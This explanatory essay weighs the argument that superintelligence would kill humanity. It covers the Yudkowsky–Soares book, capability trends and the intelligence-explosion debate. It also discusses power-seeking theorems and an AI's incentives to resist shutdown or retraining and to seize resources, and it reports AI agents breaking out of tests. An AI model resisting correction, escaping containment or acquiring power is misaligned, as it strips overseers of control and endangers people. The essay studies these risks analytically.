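# Is Building Artificial General Intelligence Likely to Be Lethal? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Probabilities

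## What exactly is being claimed?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the first machines far more capable than people will probably kill everyone. They expect engineers to learn how to make such machines powerful well before learning how to determine what the machines pursue. The argument does not assume that the machines will hate anyone. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and Nate Soares, its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Many other researchers think the danger is real but much smaller, and some critics regard talk of extinction as a sales pitch or a distraction.

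### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is a system much more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term "AGI" because people disagree so much about its meaning, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book. They write about superintelligence instead, and define it as exceeding "every human at almost every mental task".

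The most famous version of the argument is, strictly, about superintelligence rather than AGI. Its proponents connect it to AGI in two ways. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that systems of human-level generality would quickly lead to superintelligence, since engineers can redesign, enlarge and speed up a digital system, and the system could join in that work. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book also contends that an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster and work around the clock. For a reader who doubts both links, the argument applies only to superintelligence.

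American officials now use the word "superintelligence" differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, ties the new term to the existing legal definition of AI, so in federal documents it covers AI of any strength.

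An aligned system has goals and dispositions that its makers intend and that are safe for people. A misaligned one pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. Saying that a system has a goal does not imply that it has feelings. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, they mean only that it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. Control is the makers' ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever its goals. The predicted disaster requires both alignment and control to fail, because a company might contain a misaligned system by restricting what it can reach, and a well-aligned system might do no harm even with nobody in charge of it.

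Extinction means the death of every human being. Disempowerment means that people permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In an explainer republished by Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Sam Schechner gives examples of disempowerment without extinction. People might hand decisions to machines until they no longer understand their own situation, or AI systems might keep them as pets. He also distinguishes loss of control from misuse, such as a person asking an AI to design a deadly virus. Misuse could be just as lethal, but it doesn't require a misaligned system, and the argument examined here does not depend on it.

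### How a model gets its behaviour

Much of the worry starts from the way companies now make AI. A large language model is a neural network, which is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first, and training adjusts them in small steps. The training program feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6 and a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.7. The program uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, then nudges every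 weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for months, over trillions of words.

The result is a network that continues text well. To turn it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks, developers then use reinforcement learning. The network produces whole answers, or series of actions such as editing files and running programs, and a scorer grades each attempt. The score may come from human raters, from a second network trained to imitate them, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machine goals originate in this kind of pressure. Training that rewards success on long tasks also rewards whatever leads to success, including persisting and removing obstacles.

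Developers choose the texts, tasks and scoring rules used to train a network, but they never write a goal into it. Some also write long descriptions of the character they want and use these to produce examples and grades. The weights end up encoding whatever dispositions happened to score well. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted" and compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot read its behaviour from its DNA. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have made progress but cannot yet list a large model's goals from its weights.

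The comparison is fair with respect to legibility, but opacity only prevents the makers from confirming by inspection that a system's goals are good; it does not make those goals bad. Kraus adds that developers can pause, test and change a model, whereas no engineer could do this with natural selection.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Somebody will build AI systems far more capable than people.
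2. If the builders use methods like today's, the systems' goals will probably not be the intended ones.
3. Almost any unintended goal gives such a system reasons to resist people: to stop them from altering it or switching it off, and to take resources that they need.
4. A system that capable could win the conflict.
5. There is no second attempt, because the first failure of this kind kills the people who would have learned from it.

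If all five premises hold, the first superintelligence probably kills everyone. The premise that machines far more capable than people are coming depends on the pace of progress and on whether ability levels off near the human range. The premise about unintended goals depends on whether safe goals are harder to build in than ability. The premise about resistance depends on whether a system with the wrong goals would have reason to act against its makers, and whether engineers could still make a capable agent accept correction. The premise that the system could win depends on whether it would have a way to kill everyone once outside human control. The premise that there is no second attempt depends on whether trials on weaker systems can make stronger ones safe. The behaviour of existing models gives some evidence on goals and resistance, and any stated probability of extinction is a judgement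 on all five premises together.

One softer version of the argument, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, has nearly the same structure: developers will very likely build some advanced systems to pursue goals, those goals "may tend to be bad", the systems will likely have the power to achieve them against human will, and so there is "some chance" of a future opposed to human welfare. The list also gives a counter-argument, that people with very different goals, some of them bad, already manage to coordinate. This objection weakens the strong version more than the softer one, because even an occasional failure of coordination would leave "some chance" of a bad outcome.

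AI Impacts' short version also has no premise about second attempts. In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the lethality to the need to succeed on what he calls the first critical try, which is the first operation of a system able to kill everyone if misaligned. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. Irreversibility alone is not enough to support this premise, because engineers have often got a dangerous thing right the first time by learning from smaller ones. The argument also requires that the lessons of weaker systems fail when the stronger one arrives. Kraus finds that the book does not make clear why we should expect such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to be fatal.

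### Possible, likely, nearly certain

People often conflate three claims of very different strength: that AI could cause human extinction, that it is likely to, and that it almost certainly will if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

Only the mildest version of the claim has wide support among prominent researchers. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A person can sign that statement while putting the chance of extinction at a few per cent, since even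 a small chance of everyone dying would justify a high priority. Yudkowsky's essay on MIRI's website cites the statement as a sign that the lethal danger of AGI is now "a fairly commonly accepted view", but the signatures show only that the signatories think the danger is worth acting on, not that they share his estimate of its size.

Fewer people claim that extinction is likely, and even they waver. MIRI quotes Hinton putting the existential threat above 50 per cent on one occasion and the chance of extinction within twenty years at 10 per cent on another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes the mildest claim, though in alarming words. He wrote in September 2026 that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the risk over the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

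Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim. They write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This claim is conditional, so someone who expected governments to forbid such systems could accept it and still expect humanity to survive. MIRI itself maintains that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. The condition is also somewhat vague. If a company built a superintelligence and people lived, a defender of the claim could reply that the techniques had changed enough to fall outside it. The claim would be easier to test if Yudkowsky and Soares had said in advance which changes in technique would count.

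Yudkowsky limits the claim further in his essay on MIRI's website, where he accepts that alignment is possible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. He illustrates this with the history of neural networks. For decades most of them used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later popularised max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function was much simpler and worked far better, but it took decades to find. He expects people to have only the alignment equivalent of sigmoids when they face the first dangerous system.

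He also sets a remarkably low bar for success. He would count alignment as solved if anyone survived, and he would accept a powerful and useful AGI that had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require proof of safety or an exact match with human values. Critics therefore cannot refute him by arguing that alignment need not be perfect, because he agrees. But the low bar also makes his thesis easier to refute. If a superintelligence took over the world and kept a few thousand people in a reserve, his measure would count that as a success, although nearly everyone else would consider it an existential catastrophe. Evidence that machines might spare some of us would therefore damage his thesis without being much comfort.

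### Where the claim comes from

The parts of the argument predate the machines it concerns. In a talk of about 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised the problem of goals. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

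The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014), while Yudkowsky and others developed them on the internet forum LessWrong. For years Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, tried to solve the technical problem. On 1 April 2022, he announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. The post was presented as an April Fool's joke, but few readers took it as one. He published a list of his reasons that June, and the essay on MIRI's website is a revised version. He and Soares had come to believe that their research would be too little, too late, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, and they turned to warning the public.

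*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a *New York Times* bestseller, is the main product of that turn. The first of its three parts argues that engineers grow AI without understanding it, that training does not give a system the goals its trainers had in mind, and that people would lose a conflict with something much cleverer. The second part is a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. The third describes what might prevent this, chiefly an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. The book declines to predict dates or the details of the defeat, which it calls "hard calls". It calls the outcome an "easy call", much as one can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player without knowing its moves. The comparison assumes that the contest resembles chess, where both sides start with equal forces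 and skill decides almost everything. Kraus doubts this, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power.

The question reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that his former employer and OpenAI were racing to build technology that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger's message of agreement came minutes later. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* recounts that hundreds of AI employees had already signed an open letter in July calling for a slowdown. Over the summer, the public had also learned that AI agents from both companies had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. By the end of September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

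Some investors, including David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump, see the companies' warnings as part of a plan to burden smaller competitors with regulation. That charge is harder to bring against an employee who resigns than against the firm he leaves. Coxon's resignation is evidence of what an insider believes, but his belief depends on the same five premises as anyone else's. The first premise made his belief urgent, because both Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that they were close to building AI systems that could improve themselves without human input.

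## Will machines be built that are far more capable than people?

The case for the first premise starts from two observations. AI systems have grown steadily more capable for years, with no clear sign of levelling off near the human range. They also now do some of the work of improving AI, which could speed up progress. The premise sets no deadline. If machines far more capable than people arrive in 2060 instead of 2028, the rest of the argument still applies, though people would have longer to prepare.

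### What the measures show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. At the 80 per cent level, that length rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

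The method works only while the set contains tasks that the best models fail. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of METR's hardest problems, which made it hard to estimate the upper limit of its ability or to tell whether a recent acceleration was real. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

A more damaging criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. On real work there, models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long for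 Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of that gap arises because METR bases human time on a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four. Models would also close a fixed gap of 33 in less than two years at one doubling every four months, since it is only about five doublings. Naam's better evidence is that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would lower the figure. Still, this is the most direct evidence available that the tests overstate progress on messy work.

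A second kind of measure combines many tests into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An index of this kind is limited by the tests it combines, most of which consist of problems with answers that a machine can check.

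The companies also estimate how much of their own research AI carries out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. This measure bears most directly on the premise, but it is also the easiest to doubt, because Anthropic chose the definition of "led" and used its own models to make the ratings, and because the last tasks left may be the ones that AI finds hardest.

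### Is intelligence one quantity?

Putting AI systems on a single scale assumes that there is something to measure. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker denies this. In the autumn of 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about the danger from AI. Pinker answered with an open letter instead, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) he calls competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth.

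In his letter, he accused those who predict disaster of treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that his argument needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation improves on the last, and nobody can show why the improvement should stop just below the human level, then AI will at some point pass that level. He adds evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. For AI, he cites work by Ruan,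 Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' test scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper which argued that no machine could be bigger than a person because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger.

Alexander has the stronger case in this exchange about the direction of progress. He and Pinker had already argued about GPT-3 in 2022. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. Later models stopped making those blunders. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*.

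The 80 per cent figure, however, shows only that a model which beats another at one thing will usually beat it at the rest, not how far each ability is from the human level. A system could be brilliant at mathematics and still be worse than people at something it needs in order to outdo them. Alexander concedes that today's systems are uneven in this way, but he expects continued improvement to lift even their weakest abilities past ours. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it leaves open how long the unevenness will last.

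Pinker's point about experiment is harder to answer in general, though it is stronger in some fields than in others. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and it produced the most striking results of 2026. Alexander credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. If that proof stands, lack of experiment is no barrier in that field. In biology, by contrast, greater intelligence does not make cells grow faster. AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on computers, so a machine can conduct them without hands, but they use expensive chips and some take weeks. If AI systems are to improve themselves, it matters a great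 deal how much that waiting slows the research.

### When does self-improvement run away?

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each machine helps to design a better one. Whether the loop explodes depends on two numbers, *s* and *c*. Each improvement makes research *s* times as fast, and the next improvement takes *c* times as much work as the last, so each step takes *c*/*s* times as long as the step before.

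Suppose the first improvement takes twelve months and doubles the speed of research, and that every later one doubles it again, so *s* is 2. If each improvement needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third 27 and the fourth about 40. Research is by then running at eight times its original speed, but the work needed has grown faster, so the loop dies out. If each improvement needs only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. In theory, an unlimited number of these shrinking steps would fit into four years. In practice, the supply of chips and electricity would stop the process well before that, but it might not stop until the systems were far more capable than human researchers.

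In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives reasons to expect the loop to die out. One is that good ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips for decades, but each doubling came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the terms used above, *c* is large. Another is that processes have bottlenecks. When one part of a job speeds up, the other parts still limit the overall speed, which keeps *s* small.

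In a July note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI lets them produce eight times as much code. Under the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, their total output would be 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.83, times what it was. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, a more general formula gives between 2.33 and 2.66 times. The true figure may be lower still, because AI may write longer code than a person would to do the same job.

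The best evidence on the other side came in November from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models did not cause the change. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to the use of AI in research. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks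 had changed several times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The error could also be in the opposite direction if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

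A bigger difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He may be right, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in favour of that judgement.

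This evidence does not show that the loop now sustains itself, because the pace can also double when a company spends more. A loop that would die out if spending were frozen can appear to sustain itself while spending grows. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company also spends on staff and experiments, but it fits poorly with the estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent. People also remain essential. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

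Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. If they are accurate, though, a bottleneck could explain the difference between twelve and two. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and did nothing for the remaining 45 per cent, the whole job would go about twice as fast. Even if AI made that 55 per cent instantaneous, the overall speed-up would be only about 2.2 times. With such a bottleneck, much further acceleration would depend on AI taking over work that it cannot yet help with, such as "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth trying.

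The loop therefore appears to be getting stronger, but nobody has shown that it can yet run without growing human effort and spending. The premise does not strictly require that, because ordinary progress like that seen since 2020 would also eventually pass the human level if it continued. A loop that never becomes self-sustaining could still bring the date forward.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden leap. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as organisations learn to use it, and that in fields such as medicine, rules and caution slow this further. They also distinguish intelligence from power,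 which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Tools and institutions have made people far more powerful than their ancestors, though human brains have changed little, and people can use AI as another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of attempts to put a probability on extinction.

The opposing view is best known from *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander co-wrote it. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves, and in one ending they exterminate humanity. The story's answer to the point about slow adoption is that AI systems can improve themselves before hospitals or factories adopt them. This requires only that a few AI companies use their own products, which those companies are especially eager to do.

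This answer addresses the argument from diffusion but not every version of the doubt behind it. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, has said that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI to have many more of the practical skills that matter in a complicated world, and that inertia will delay any complete transformation of society. The OpenAI and Google figures suggest he has a point about skills, since both companies have strong incentives to use AI and still report reliable success only on short tasks. His point about inertia, like most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, is more about what a superintelligence could do once built than about whether someone will build one, since a laboratory could do so while most offices were still learning to use the previous system.

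### When might it happen?

Kokotajlo's group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that could write software entirely on its own, though some of the group expected it later. By early 2026 the group had moved that milestone to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, which draws on *The Guardian*. In August the AI Futures Project (2026) reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. Its forecasts then included an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

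Because of METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an AI able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's November update, in which all the forecasters thought such a system would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of the recent acceleration at about 4 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks an AI able to take over AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and he warns against expecting full superintelligence that year.

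These forecasts deserve attention, partly because the forecasters lengthened their timelines when progress looked slow. But the forecasts do not add much independent evidence. The group said METR's report influenced its update more than anything else, so a mistake in that report would also affect the new dates. The report rests largely on material that the forecasters could not see. Pinker noted on 23 November that the year in the scenario's title was about six weeks away. OpenAI, which may be optimistic about its own work, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

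Surveys of the wider field have produced much later dates, although the largest predates the current generation of models. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined answers implied an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Asking when machines could fully take over every occupation, however, produced a date of 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when it would come.

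## Why would a system with the wrong goals act against its makers?

The third premise is that almost any unintended goal, even one that looks harmless, would give a capable system reasons to resist people. This would apply, for example, to an advanced system that cared only about calculating the digits of π, even though its makers might expect no more trouble from it than from a pocket calculator.

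### From any goal to the same means

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom defended it in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals, but it doesn't determine what those goals are. A stronger version of the chess engine Stockfish would find better moves but still play to win. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

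This thesis concerns only what is possible. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and as the philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), a system trained for one task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things it could want. But the argument for danger requires only a real chance that a very intelligent system ends up with a bad goal, so goals need not be random.

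The argument that a bad goal is dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would have reasons to use the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Bostrom lists similar aims: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

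A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as it can would have several reasons to act against its makers, and none of them depends on anything special about π. If its makers switch it off, it will calculate no more digits, so it has a reason to keep running. If they retrain it to pursue a different goal, it will stop calculating, so it has a reason to protect its present goal. It also has a reason to acquire more processors and electricity, because they would yield more digits. Finally, it has a reason to remove people, because they might switch it off and they use energy and materials that could go into processors.

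These steps, however, rely on an unstated comparison between cooperating and resisting. Let *V* be the value, judged by the machine's own goal, that it expects from continuing to run, and let its value when off be zero. Suppose its makers will switch it off with probability *q* if it cooperates and with a lower probability *r* if it resists, and let *c* be the value it loses by resisting. Cooperation is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* and resistance (1 − *r*)*V* − *c*, so resistance is the better choice only if (*q* − *r*)*V* is greater than *c*. For the π machine, *V* is huge because there is always another digit, and *c* is small because the machine has no other goal. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

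### What the power-seeking theorem proves

For a long time the case for convergence relied on examples like these, and sceptics suspected that its supporters were projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2021.

Turner and colleagues model the agent's world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is the plan that collects the most reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it, roughly, by averaging the best results an agent can reach from a given state across all possible reward functions.

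Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leaves the world in outcome A for good, or stay on and choose outcome B, C or D, which is also permanent. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and assume that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best in only one case in four. If staying on led to *n* outcomes, switching off would be best in one case in *n* + 1, or about 1 per cent when *n* is a hundred. Staying on also gives the agent more power, because the highest of three rewards averages 3/4, while a single reward averages 1/2.

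The theorem does not need random draws. Suppose a reward function favours switching off, giving 10 to outcome A and 5, 2 and 0 to the others. There are 24 ways to reassign these numbers to the four outcomes, and only six give the 10 to A. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, which applies when the long-run outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the two sets do not overlap. For any reward function, at least as many reassignments then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

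### Where the theorem stops

The result assumes that agents choose perfectly in a finite world they can observe completely, and real systems may violate all of these assumptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can observe only part of the situation in most real tasks and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to still hold.

The result about shutdown also assumes an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. If the agent instead counts only the reward at the next moment, and staying on leads first to a single "still running" state, it compares one randomly drawn reward with another and is equally likely to favor shutdown or staying on. Many AI systems in use today work on one task and stop, so their designers may have given them little reason to value what happens afterwards.

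The theorems also assume that every reassignment of rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not choose among reassignments at random, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Training a language model also differs from picking a reward function at random and computing the best plan for it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well on the tasks used, which may never have involved a choice about shutdown. In a forum exchange about the theorems, Elstner accepts that they describe what happens when someone selects from a collection of possible agents, which is weaker than predicting what one trained agent will do. He points to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards trained agents.

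Even within the mathematics, more power is not always the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The route to greater power is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from keeping options open to harming people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

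### Useful to have, costly to pursue

Bostrom argues that because certain things would be useful for most goals, most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire such things at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs already assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about the cost, *c*. But the reply still has force because the chance of success, which affects *q* − *r*, grows with ability whatever the agent wants.

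Gallow then grants much of Bostrom's argument. He supposes that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has desires sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This helps to explain the one-in-four figure above. If staying on led to B, C or D by chance, switching off would be best half the time. Staying on is best in three cases out of four only because the agent can choose among the outcomes later.

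He finds three biases. The first is that, when Sia has more than two options, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Under his assumptions, the spread in how much she might like an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. The certain act is therefore more often her favourite, and also more often the one she likes least. The bias can be slight. In one of his illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias hardly supports the fear of takeover, since an attack on humanity would leave a great deal to chance.

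Sia is also more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues found. But Gallow shows that this is not the same as caring about survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six and otherwise offers her the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to start with roulette, because it leads to more possible choices.

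The remaining bias, towards keeping her present desires, comes closest to what Bostrom feared. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a third, *a* with altered desires. If the values she places on these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. A system with this bias might resist retraining.

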